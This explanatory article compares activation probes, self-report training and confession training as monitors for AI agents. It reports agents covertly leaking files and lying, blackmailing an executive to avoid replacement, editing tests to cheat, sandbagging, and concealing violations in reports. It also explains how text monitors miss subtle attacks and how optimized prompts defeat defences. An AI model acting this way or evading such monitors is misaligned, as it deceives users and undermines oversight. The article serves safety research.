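# Self-report training and activation probes as AI monitors: reuse across models and cost of deployment

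## What the two kinds of monitor are, and what can be reused

An AI monitor is a system that checks a deployed model for harmful requests or harmful behaviour. Companies that run large language models use monitors partly because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not robust enough on its own. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in describing the monitors that Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models. Companies also need monitors because many models now work as agents, with access to email, files and code, and they sometimes do harmful things that nobody asked for and deny it afterwards.

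Two kinds of monitor use the monitored model itself. In self-report training, developers train a model further to disclose its own misbehaviour, either while acting or when asked later. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An alternative to both is a text monitor, a separate model that reads only the monitored model's inputs and outputs.

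### An agent that leaks a file

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email and shared drive. An employee asks the agent to send a supplier the delivery schedule for March. The agent sends the schedule along with the company's confidential price list, but tells the employee only that the schedule is on its way. This scenario is plausible. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites experiments in which agents under pressure leaked company information, and a press report of a coding agent that deleted a live company database and then lied to the user about it.

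A text monitor would receive the employee's request, the agent's email command and the closing message. A competent monitor will probably catch the leak if the attachment is named "price_list_confidential.pdf". But if the file is named "march_v2.pdf" and its contents never appear in the transcript, the monitor has very little evidence of the leak.

A probe would read the model's internal numbers while the agent writes the email. The agent opened the price list earlier, so those numbers may still carry information about what the file is. The probe outputs a single score, say 0.93, for a property its developers chose in advance, such as "discloses confidential material". The score does not show which file was leaked, and a probe for cyberattacks would probably miss the leak.

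A self-report is a sentence the model writes about what it did. If the company asks whether it sent anything beyond the schedule, a suitably trained model might answer that it attached the price list, and the company could then ask why. Developers can also train the model to raise a flag at the moment it acts. The weakness is that the same model that leaked the file also writes the report, and without special training it may well deny leaking it.

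So far, researchers have mostly used the two methods for different tasks. The Gemini probes check what users type for signs of a cyberattack, while the self-reports in *Spilling the Beans* concern hidden objectives the model itself is pursuing. Either method could be used for other tasks, but because their usual tasks differ, figures for one often can't be compared directly with figures for the other.

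### Tokens, activations and updates

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and the length of each vector the model's width. Activations are the vectors at a given layer, one per token. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 produces about 131 million of these numbers for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Probes usually use only a small part of them. Kramár and colleagues, for example, use one layer from the middle of the model. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the only extra computation is the probe's own.

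A model's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, changing its behaviour by changing the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 LoRA adapter adds two thin matrices with about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% of the original number.

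Operators can merge an adapter into the model permanently or switch it on and off. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) puts self-report in an adapter that stays off while the model does its ordinary work and comes on only afterwards, to review what the model wrote.

Quantization stores a model's weights or activations at lower precision, for instance 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run. QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on top of a quantized model. A deployed model may undergo any of these changes as a matter of routine, and each can alter the activations that a probe depends on.

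### Why equal width does not mean equal coordinates

A probe fitted to one model of width 4,096 will run on any other model of that width, but its outputs may not mean anything. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two open models with the same width and number of layers, and found that the probes did no better than chance.

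A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has width 2 and a probe's score is the first coordinate. A harmful request lands at (3, 1) and a harmless one at (−2, 1), so the probe separates them with scores of 3 and −2. In a second model, whose internal space is rotated by a quarter circle, the same requests land at (−1, 3) and (−1, −2), and the old probe returns −1 for both. The second model has lost no information, because the distinction has moved to the second coordinate, and a probe that uses that coordinate gets 3 and −2 again.

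Such a second model can behave exactly like the first. If the next layer reads an activation h through weights W, it receives hW. If we rotate every activation by a matrix Q, where QQᵀ = I, and replace W with QᵀW, the next layer still receives (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) works this through for a transformer, the standard design of language models, and finds one obstruction, the normalization step that rescales h before the next layer reads it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives a way to rewrite that step so that any such rotation of the residual stream yields an equivalent model. The two models make identical predictions, so their outputs give no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over the other.

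*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a very small open model, trained from different random starting points. The copies' internal coordinates seemed to differ by a random rotation. A sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations down into features) fitted to one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess. After a single fitted rotation, it worked almost as well as an autoencoder fitted to the second copy. The paper is a single-author preprint, and McCann says the result still needs testing on models above 10 billion parameters. Models from different companies also differ in training data, width and depth, so they should be harder to align than these copies.

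Some structure survives retraining. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small image network several times and got different coordinates each time, but the distances between examples stayed about the same. Across a wider set of networks, they found that the angles between examples survive too. Bakker and Louizos rely on this when they try to build probes that transfer. A fine-tuned or quantized copy of a model differs from a retrained one because it starts in the original's coordinates and may only drift away from them.

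### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most monitors return a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the operator chooses. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so a recall figure means little without the FPR at the same threshold. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

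Research papers often report AUROC (or AUC) instead, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to deployment. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms needs to know how the monitor performs at a very low FPR, but AUROC averages performance over every possible FPR. Bakker and Louizos found that moving probes between models reduced recall at 10% FPR more than it reduced AUROC.

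A low FPR matters more when harmful requests are rarer. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall at a 1% FPR. The monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one in 112 flagged requests is harmful. With an FPR of 0.01% and the same recall, false alarms fall to about 100, and nearly half of all alarms are real.

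None of this shows up in test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, which are common. On such a set, the original monitor would produce 90 true alarms for every false one. Dietz and colleagues tested their method on an even split, and their best version correctly passed 95.3% of the clean responses, an FPR of 4.7%. At that rate, the 999,900 harmless requests above would produce about 47,000 false alarms. That rate may be tolerable for auditing a suspect model, which is what they designed the method for, but screening all traffic with it would require a second stage.

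Operators often add a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute screens every request and passes only the uncertain cases to a monitor that uses more. Kramár and colleagues pair a probe with a prompted language model in this way.

### Five things that might carry over

Suppose the company in the first example replaces the model behind its agent. Whether it can reuse its monitor depends on what counts as the monitor. The term could refer to at least five things: the labelled data, the recipe, the fitted monitor, the threshold, and the evidence that the monitor works.

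Labelled data can be reused for another model when the labels describe something other than the original model. A prompt that asks for malware is harmful whichever model receives it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on school-level questions with right and wrong answers, which would also work for another model. Other data are specific to one model. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) sampled replies from Qwen3.6-27B and had a second model write questions and answers about how Qwen behaves. Another model would need new answers because it behaves differently. Probe training data have the same limitation when the labels describe a model's replies rather than its prompts.

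The recipe is the procedure for building a monitor, including which examples to collect, how to train, and what to ask. Recipe reuse means repeating that procedure on a new model, which produces a newly fitted monitor. Developers can repeat self-report training on any model whose owner allows fine-tuning, and they can repeat the recipe for a probe on any model whose activations they can access.

The fitted monitor is what training produces. For a probe, it is a set of weights tied to one model's activation coordinates, and reusing it means applying those weights unchanged to another model. For self-report training, it is the fine-tuned model or the adapter. An adapter also works on activations, so a rotation of the coordinates that stops a probe from working would stop the adapter from working too.

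A threshold can fail on a new model even when the fitted monitor still ranks requests well. If every score rises by 0.2, the ranking and therefore the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold that used to flag 1% of harmless requests may now flag many more. A yes-or-no self-report has no numerical threshold to adjust, though a new model may be more or less likely to answer yes.

Evidence is the easiest of the five to overlook. A measured recall of 90% applies to one monitor on one model, tested on one set of cases. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, concludes that a model's probes should be rechecked by default after fine-tuning. The same caution seems right for a self-report, because it is a behaviour of the model and can change when the model does.

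For a move to a separately trained model, a reasonable starting guess looks like this:

| | Self-report training | Probe | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Yes, unless they describe the old model | Yes, unless they describe the old model's replies | Yes |
| Recipe | Yes, given access to fine-tuning | Yes, given access to activations | Yes, though there may be no need to repeat it |
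| Fitted monitor | No | Not in its ordinary form | Yes |
| Threshold | Needs a new check | Needs a new setting | Probably, after a check |
| Evidence that it works | Weak support only | Weak support only | In part |

The comparison includes text monitors because, as the last column shows, they run on any model's text without refitting, which makes them more portable than the other two kinds. Duan makes the same point about text-based guardrails in general, and adds that they cannot read the internal states that precede an output. Text monitors can also be expensive. Kramár and colleagues note that using a comparably capable model to check every interaction could double the cost of the service. The 2024 abstract of *Activation Monitoring* describes simple probes as competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy and the errors of the two as uncorrelated, which is an argument for running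 both.

### The claim to test

The simple claim that self-report training is reusable and probes are not has some basis. Bakker and Louizos observe that developers typically build a probe for a single model, and that a new model may require collecting labelled activations, choosing a layer, and fitting and validating the probe again. Dietz and colleagues object that probes need retraining with new examples for each property, whereas their self-report generalizes across topics. Their objection concerns reuse for new kinds of misbehaviour on the same model, not reuse on a new model.

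The claim also compares unlike things, because it says that the recipe for self-report training can be reused but that a fitted probe cannot. A company that fine-tunes its new model to report on itself still has to pay for a training run and new tests. Whether that is better value than refitting a probe depends on how reliably the training works on other models, how much a model can change before an existing probe stops working, and how much each monitor costs to run and maintain.

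## Training a model to flag its misbehaviour as it acts

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are short structured instructions, such as "send this email" or "delete this file", that the software around the model carries out. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) gave agents an extra tool, `report_scheming()`, and trained them to call it whenever they covertly misbehave. They call this method self-incrimination. They define scheming as pursuing a goal while strategically concealing it from the agent's overseers.

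The method aims to make the agent report its misbehaviour, not to prevent it. If the agent in the earlier example was going to leak the price list, it would still do so after this training, but it would also raise a flag. Lee and colleagues accept this because training a model to have good goals does not always work, and they want a safeguard that still helps when that training fails. Text monitors are the usual safeguard of this kind, but the agent may have better information about what it is doing.

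### How the training works

Lee and colleagues started with 45 simulated environments that give an agent tools to use. In each one, the agent receives a main task from a user and an instruction to pursue a hidden side task alongside it. The researchers ran each model they wanted to train in these environments and recorded its trajectories, which are the full sequences of messages, tool calls and results from each run. Filtering left about 400 contrastive pairs of trajectories per model. Each pair presumably matches a run with the side task to a comparable run without it, so that the model also learns when not to use the reporting tool.

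A labeller then marked every tool call that contributed to the side task, and Lee and colleagues inserted a call to `report_scheming()` next to each one. Labelling was much easier than monitoring because the labeller could read the full task specification, including the hidden part, so it did not have to guess whether an odd file copy was part of the side task.

The last step was supervised fine-tuning, which makes the text of the edited trajectories more probable. For a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it reduces the loss

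L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model gives a low probability to the tokens that actually come next. The inserted call is now part of the sequence, so training makes the model more likely to produce it in that situation. In a clean run the sequence continues without the call, and training makes the call less likely there. The model wrote most of the remaining text itself (researchers call such data "on-policy"), so that text is already probable and gives training little reason to change anything else.

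### One run before and after labelling

The following run is invented. It changes the price-list example by giving the agent a hidden instruction to get the price list to the supplier without the employee noticing.

| What the agent does | Which task it serves | What the labeller's marks add |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the drive for the March schedule | Main | Nothing |
| Opens the schedule | Main | Nothing |
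| Opens the confidential price list | Side | `report_scheming()` |
| Copies the price list to "march_v2.pdf" | Side | `report_scheming()` |
| Emails both files to the supplier | Main and side | `report_scheming()` |
| Tells the employee that the schedule is on its way | Main | Nothing |

Labelling adds three flags to the run, which otherwise looks like ordinary file handling followed by a misleading message to the employee. The message leaves out the leak but gets no flag because it is not a tool call.

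A model that can flag each step has several chances to report misbehaviour during a run. If one flag is enough to count as detection, and the model flags each harmful step with a probability of 0.4, independently of the others, then a run with five harmful steps has a 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% chance of detection. Real steps are not independent, because a model that doesn't treat the third step as scheming probably won't treat the fourth as scheming either.

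By the same arithmetic, false alarms are more likely on longer harmless runs. If the model had a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm at each tool call, about 4.4% of harmless runs with 45 tool calls would contain at least one.

### Measuring undetected attacks

Lee and colleagues call a run in which the agent pursues the side task an attack. Their main metric is the undetected successful attack rate:

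P(attack succeeds) × P(undetected | attack succeeds).

Suppose an agent attempts the side task in 200 runs and completes it in 120, and its monitor misses 30 of those 120. The attack success rate is 120/200 = 0.6. The monitor's miss rate on successful attacks is 30/120 = 0.25, so its recall on them is 75%. The rate of undetected successful attacks is therefore 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, or 30 runs in 200. Failed attacks do not count towards this rate, whether or not the monitor detects them.

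A developer can lower this rate by making attacks fail more often or by detecting more of the ones that succeed. Two defences can therefore have the same score even if one trains an agent to refuse hidden instructions and the other trains an agent that carries them out and reports itself.

### Results in 15 new environments

Lee and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through OpenAI's and Google's public fine-tuning services. They tested the models in 15 environments not used in training, drawn from three existing benchmarks. In APPS Code Backdooring, the agent hides a backdoor in code it writes; in BashArena, it administers a computer system; and in SHADE-Arena, it does simulated office work. *Think Fast* (2026) describes SHADE-Arena as 17 pairs of tasks, each combining a harmless main task with a covert one, such as stealing the access key to a payment service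 or installing a rule that silently deletes login alerts. The test runs had a median of 39 to 51 tool calls, about twice the median in training.

| Model | Undetected successful attacks before training | After training | Estimated share of successful attacks reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% | 78% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. It assumes that the models had no monitor before training, so every successful attack went undetected, and that training did not change how often attacks succeeded. For GPT-4.1, about 11% of successful attacks (6/56) went unreported, which leaves 89% reported. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's rate of successful attacks stayed the same after training. If the assumptions also hold for the other two models, GPT-4.1 mini did not report about four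 in ten of its successful attacks, a much weaker result than GPT-4.1's.

These figures compare each model with itself. To compare self-incrimination with text monitors, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 (the strong monitor) and GPT-4.1 mini (the weak one) read the agent's transcripts and score how suspicious they were. They set the threshold so that a monitor flagged 5% of honest runs. Averaged over the 15 environments, self-incrimination left fewer successful attacks undetected than the strong monitor did. It kept this advantage when the monitor could also read the reasoning in the agent's private scratchpad, and when the researchers had trained the monitor on the same trajectories.

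Lee and colleagues think this comparison favours the monitor, because few companies would pay for a monitor as capable as the agent or tolerate a 5% FPR. They are surely right about the FPR, since even at 1%, false alarms far outnumber real ones when harmful requests are rare. *Think Fast* sets a stricter threshold for its own SHADE-Arena monitor, 80 out of 100, which corresponds to a 1% FPR.

The self-reporting models raised almost no false alarms on harmless runs. This is more impressive than it would be for a monitor that makes one judgement per run, because a run of 45 tool calls offers 45 chances to raise a mistaken flag. The forum version of *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* adds that the models did not mistake harmless system instructions for malicious ones either. (System instructions are the standing orders that a developer gives a model before the user's first message.)

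Even if a monitor raises almost no false alarms in an experiment, it may raise too many in a large service. If a test of 1,000 harmless runs produces no false alarms, the true FPR could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual 95% bound of 3/n, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless requests in the earlier example. Confirming an FPR below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless runs with no false alarms. Lee and colleagues evaluated thousands of runs in total, many of which were attacks.

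Lee and colleagues compared self-incrimination with text monitors and with other ways of training the agent, but not with a probe. They could not have fitted a probe through public fine-tuning services, because those services do not expose a model's activations. The suggested advantage of self-reports is that a model may have information about its own behaviour that its outputs do not reveal. A probe also has access to information inside the model, so outperforming text monitors does not show that self-reports would outperform a probe.

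### Attacks that only one method catches

Detection rates differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Lee and colleagues measured this variation as the standard deviation of each method's detection rate across the 15 environments. Self-incrimination varied between a third and half as much as the text monitors. Training the monitors on the same trajectories made them more consistent, but they still varied more than self-incrimination.

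Text monitors did well when a single tool call looked suspicious, and on one such task, Download Malware, they matched or beat self-incrimination. They did worse when every step looked normal, as in Vendor Bias, where the agent favours expensive flights. Li and colleagues used a similar SHADE-Arena task, in which the agent has to arrange flights and a restaurant for conference visitors and secretly books only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more. Because each booking looks normal on its own, a monitor would have to notice that cheaper flights were available and that the agent kept choosing not to book them, whereas the agent's own context contains the instruction to do this.

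At a 5% false positive rate, the strong monitors missed between 38% and 46% of the attacks that self-incrimination caught. Lowering the threshold was not a practical fix, because some attacks went undetected even when the monitor flagged more than half of all honest runs, and many successful attacks scored as less suspicious than the median honest run.

This is a good argument for using both methods. If an operator investigates whenever either method raises an alarm, the combined FPR can't exceed the sum of the two rates. Adding self-reports with an FPR near zero to an existing text monitor would therefore produce few extra false alarms, and could catch many attacks the monitor misses.

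### Side effects on the agent

Lee and colleagues also used their data to train two versions of GPT-4.1 to behave better. One was trained to refuse when it detected conflicting hidden instructions, and the other to ignore the side task and complete only the main one. Both versions let fewer undetected attacks succeed, as self-incrimination did. But the second version's rate of following harmless system instructions fell from 97% to 4%, apparently because it had learned to ignore any system instruction that resembled a side task, malicious or not. This would make it impractical for ordinary products, which depend on system instructions.

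Self-incrimination avoided this problem. Of the training methods compared, it also changed the model's scores least on average across seven benchmarks of general ability, including tests of science, mathematics, coding, tool use and truthfulness. It needed the same number of training examples as the two alternatives, or fewer, to reach the same rate of undetected attacks.

The training has few drawbacks because it leaves nearly everything else about the agent unchanged. That includes its willingness to attack, so a flag is only useful if somebody responds to it. Since the flag comes during the run, a company could have its software hold the accompanying tool call until a person or another model has checked it. In the price-list example, the first flag would come when the agent opened the file, before it sent the email, whereas methods that question the model afterwards would be too late to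 stop the email.

### Misbehaviour that nobody asked for

In the experiments so far, the agent misbehaved because its instructions told it to. Researchers do this to get enough examples of misbehaviour to study, but the greater worry is an agent that decides to do harm on its own. A model trained to report instructed misbehaviour might not report harm it chose to do itself, because it might have learned to call the reporting tool only when its instructions contain a secret task.

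Lee and colleagues tested this with the Agentic Misalignment+ scenarios, in which an agent manages a company's inbox with the goal of serving American interests. The agent learns from the emails that an executive wants to replace it. It can stop him by blackmailing him, leaking confidential information or cancelling an emergency rescue, though nobody tells it to do any of these things.

Agents trained only on instructed misbehaviour also reported themselves in these scenarios, which reduced the rate of undetected successful attacks. Results improved as Lee and colleagues increased the number of training pairs from 42 to 131 to 395. The versions trained to refuse or ignore hidden instructions improved much less, which makes sense because these scenarios contain no hidden instructions.

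This is probably the most important result in the study, though it has limits. Blackmail and abandoning someone in an emergency are flagrant enough that a model should easily recognize them as wrong, but it may have more trouble with subtler misbehaviour, such as slightly biased research or a test that the agent knows to be inadequate. The study also used only three training-set sizes, which is too few to show where the improvement levels off. Finally, the agent's goal still came from its prompt. Li and colleagues warn that their own results on goals given in a prompt might not carry over to goals that a model acquires during training, and the same warning applies here.

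### Whether the tool works without training

Giving an agent the tool is much simpler than training it, but in the Agentic Misalignment+ scenarios, the tool alone sometimes increased the rate of harmful actions. The forum version of *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* suggests that this happened because the tool's description mentions scheming, which introduced the idea into the model's context.

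A differently worded reporting tool can reduce cheating. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave coding agents nine problems with faulty tests, where agents often cheat by editing the tests or hardcoding the expected answers. Across eight models, a tool for reporting problems with the tests reduced cheating from 23.6% of runs to 15.0%. Adding a written policy against cheating reduced it to 5.3%. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with the tool alone than with no intervention, although Gomez ran each model only 45 times per condition.

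Gomez's tool, however, lets the agent report somebody else's mistake, which gives it an alternative to cheating on an impossible task. Agents did not cheat in 98.7% of the runs where they used the tool. A self-incriminating agent has to misbehave and report in the same run, and that combination almost never occurred in Gomez's experiment.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested a situation closer to the one Lee and colleagues care about. They gave four reasoning models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor, but didn't train them in when to use the tools. The misbehaviour was following planted hints, exploiting leaked answers, and tailoring advice to a user's age or other personal attributes. They used a separate model, GPT-5, to identify which runs contained it. When reporting was optional, the models reported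 about 16% of the cases they should have. When the instructions tied the models' evaluation to using a tool, the number of reports rose to 147% of actual cases, so many must have been unwarranted or duplicated.

Across all conditions, the models reported 478 cases that the judge rated as medium or high in severity, but described 474 of them as low. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models never reported high-severity misbehaviour, but their breakdown supports the narrower claim that the models understated the severity of what they reported. A plain flag such as `report_scheming()` may suffer less from this problem if an operator investigates every flag, since the operator does not have to rely on the model's severity rating.

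Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, found another weakness in untrained reports. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol to answer questions about 100 logs in which an important database query had never returned, and to attach a structured record with a place for unresolved items. The record and the written answer both mentioned the missing data in 30 cases, and neither did in the other 70. The model could spot the problem, since it did so in all 110 logs when Rocchia asked it directly. This was an exploratory part of a small, single-author study, but it suggests that giving a model a separate place to disclose problems won't necessarily make it disclose more.

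Golchin and Wetter argue that work like that of Lee and colleagues teaches models how to use a reporting tool, when the real problem is whether they are willing to use it. I don't think this objection succeeds.

GPT-4.1 could already call tools before Lee and colleagues trained it. Their examples taught it when to call the reporting tool, and the trained models also called it in new environments where they could have stayed silent. Whether that counts as willingness depends partly on how the word is defined, and it is more useful to ask how robust the behaviour is.

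### Is the report a habit that is hard to suppress?

Lee and colleagues explain their results by comparing them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Jailbreaks are hard to prevent partly because language models have a strong tendency to continue familiar patterns. Self-incrimination training is meant to use the same tendency. If reporting becomes the natural continuation of covert misbehaviour, the model should have difficulty misbehaving without reporting it. Lee and colleagues also expect a single concrete action to be easier to train into a model than a general value such as honesty.

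Some of the results fit this explanation. The reports appeared in runs twice as long as those in training, and they varied little between tasks. But the habit only takes effect when the model recognizes that it is doing something covert and harmful. This may explain the weaker result for GPT-4.1 mini, since a smaller model should be able to pick up a habit but may be worse at recognizing when it applies. A comparison of only two models can't confirm this.

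Adversarial testing provides evidence against the strongest version of the explanation. When Lee and colleagues optimized prompts against each defence, neither self-reporting nor text monitoring withstood the attacks alone, and combining the two worked better.

Later training could also weaken the habit. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied a similar behaviour in small models. They first fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to admit when its solution to an arithmetic puzzle had failed. They then applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, and rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 runs of this second stage, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average share admitted fell only from 68% before reinforcement learning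 to 63% after it. The later training therefore did not reliably erase the habit, but it made the outcome of any single run very hard to predict.

A control experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests why. They trained the model to say "Thanks for the question" with no rule about when to say it, and after reinforcement learning the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of responses, depending on the run. When they tied the phrase to an explicit marker in the prompt, the model still followed the rule perfectly at the end of 19 of 20 runs. `report_scheming()` has a rule but no such marker, so the model has to work out from its own conduct when the rule applies. This makes the behaviour look more like admitting failure than responding to a marker.

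Feng and colleagues made admissions more consistent by penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on failed attempts, but in the 1.5-billion-parameter models this reduced the number of puzzles solved. The same percentages may not apply to a large agent that reports scheming. A sensible precaution is to do self-report training after any reinforcement learning, and to test the reports again after any further training.

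## Training a model to admit misbehaviour when asked afterwards

Most agents end a task by reporting on their work to the user, but without special training they often leave out misbehaviour. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated. The agent recognized in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification in 97% of them, but its final report disclosed the problem at least partly in only 55%. Disclosure also varies widely between models. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance after 12 of its 20 rule violations, and Qwen 3.8 27B after none of its 10. Models that broke more rules tended to disclose fewer of their violations.

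These agents often had the information and left it out. One remedy is to train the model to answer honestly when asked a separate question after it has finished. Self-report fine-tuning, honesty fine-tuning and OpenAI's confessions all do this, with different training data and questions.

### How a confession works

In 2025 Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write confessions. A confession is a second output that follows the main answer and has its own reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure:

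1. The model answers the user as usual.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession report on that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, including unstated ones, and assesses whether the answer met each of them. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
4. During training, a judge (a separate model) scores the report on whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered.

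The judge's score affects only the reward for the confession, not the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits to cheating still keeps any reward it got by cheating.

In a good confession for the price-list example, the model would mark "send the March schedule" as met and "keep confidential documents inside the company" as not met. The employee never stated the second instruction, so the model has to infer it before it can admit to breaking it.

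The judge does not need to know in advance whether the answer broke a rule, so developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks instead of building special tests of honesty. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers applied confession training 25% of the time. In those cases the model still did the task, but only the accuracy of its report counted.

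### Why admitting a violation can pay better than hiding it

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain the incentive with a hard programming task. Suppose an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. Training on the answer's reward alone will favour the trick. The model then has to report what it did. Suppose the judge accepts a false denial 50% of the time and a true admission 80% of the time (the 80% is illustrative), and each success earns one point.

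| After cheating, the model | Expected reward for the answer | Expected reward for the confession | Total if admitting forfeited the answer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Admits it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The reward for the answer is the same in both rows, so only the reward for the confession can affect what the model reports, and that reward is higher for admitting misbehaviour. The last column shows a different design, in which the model loses its answer reward if it admits misbehaviour. Denial then gets more reward, even with the same judge, which is why OpenAI keeps the two rewards separate.

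Because of this separation, confession training gives the model no reason to stop cheating, which still earns a reward of 0.5, compared with only 0.1 for an honest attempt. ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions to penalize cheating could make them less effective, since the penalty would favour dishonest models that misbehave as well as honest ones that do not.

Training can still reward honesty when the judge makes many mistakes. If the judge accepts true admissions with probability a and false denials with probability d, honesty earns more reward on average whenever a > d. Barak and colleagues expect this to hold in most cases, because the judge can check an admission by looking at one specific fault but must search the whole answer to test a denial. If the judge accepted 90% of false denials and 80% of true admissions, however, the same training would teach the model to conceal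 misbehaviour. That seems most likely when misbehaviour leaves little evidence or the work is too difficult for the judge to follow. A judge that accepts admissions too easily also rewards the model for confessing to things it did not do.

OpenAI tested confession training with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the same judge graded both the answer and the confession. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had 12 words, and the judge often accepted the label. During training, the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the rule, but the confessions improved, and by the end the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

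This is good evidence that a judge can be too weak to grade the task but strong enough to grade the confession. However, the case is a favourable one, because anyone can verify a wrong word count once the model has pointed to the sentence. Many kinds of misbehaviour are harder to confirm.

### Results for GPT-5 Thinking

The researchers ran 12 evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour such as inventing facts or breaking instructions, including one that set an impossible coding task. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 11 of the 12 evaluations, the model confessed in at least half the cases where it had misbehaved.

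OpenAI's most prominent figure is a false-negative probability of 4.4%, averaged over the evaluations. This is the share of all runs, rather than of violations, in which the model breaks its instructions and then does not confess. In 1,000 runs, 4.4% is 44 missed violations. If the model misbehaved in 440 of those runs, it did not confess to one violation in ten, but if it misbehaved in 88, it did not confess to half of them.

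For the five evaluations of hallucination (stating invented facts), *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives a full breakdown:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

Recall here is 39.2/(39.2 + 2.9), or about 93%, and the false-positive rate is 11.0/(11.0 + 42.2), or about 21%. The four shares add up to only 95.3%. Depending on how the missing runs are classified, recall could be between 84% and 94%, and the false-positive rate between 19% and 27%.

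The recall is impressive, but the false positive rate is far too high for screening ordinary traffic. A model that confessed to a fifth of its sound answers would produce about 200,000 false confessions on the 999,900 harmless requests in the earlier example. The rate might be lower in normal use, since these questions were chosen because the model tends to get them wrong. OpenAI also describes the errors as typically benign and due to honest confusion. A false confession to an invented fact may be harmless to a user who checks the fact, but somebody still has to deal with the alarm.

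Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after training, using a newer and somewhat better training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model rarely accused itself in those cases. After bad behaviour, the untrained model often said it was unsure whether it had broken an instruction, and training made it much more likely to name the one it had broken.

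The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model learns that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%. The trained model's confessions appeared to get worse on this test, but when the researchers read the responses counted as failures to confess, they found that most were borderline. In these, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

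### Violations that the model does not recognize

A model can confess only to violations it recognizes. If it believes an invented fact, or does not realize that the file it attached is confidential, its honest report will be that nothing went wrong.

OpenAI accepts this and argues that it matters less for the worst cases. Almost all the misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake, and few looked like attempts to mislead. Barak and colleagues add that deliberate misbehaviour should be the easiest kind to confess, since a model that cheated on purpose can explain how it did so and provide the evidence.

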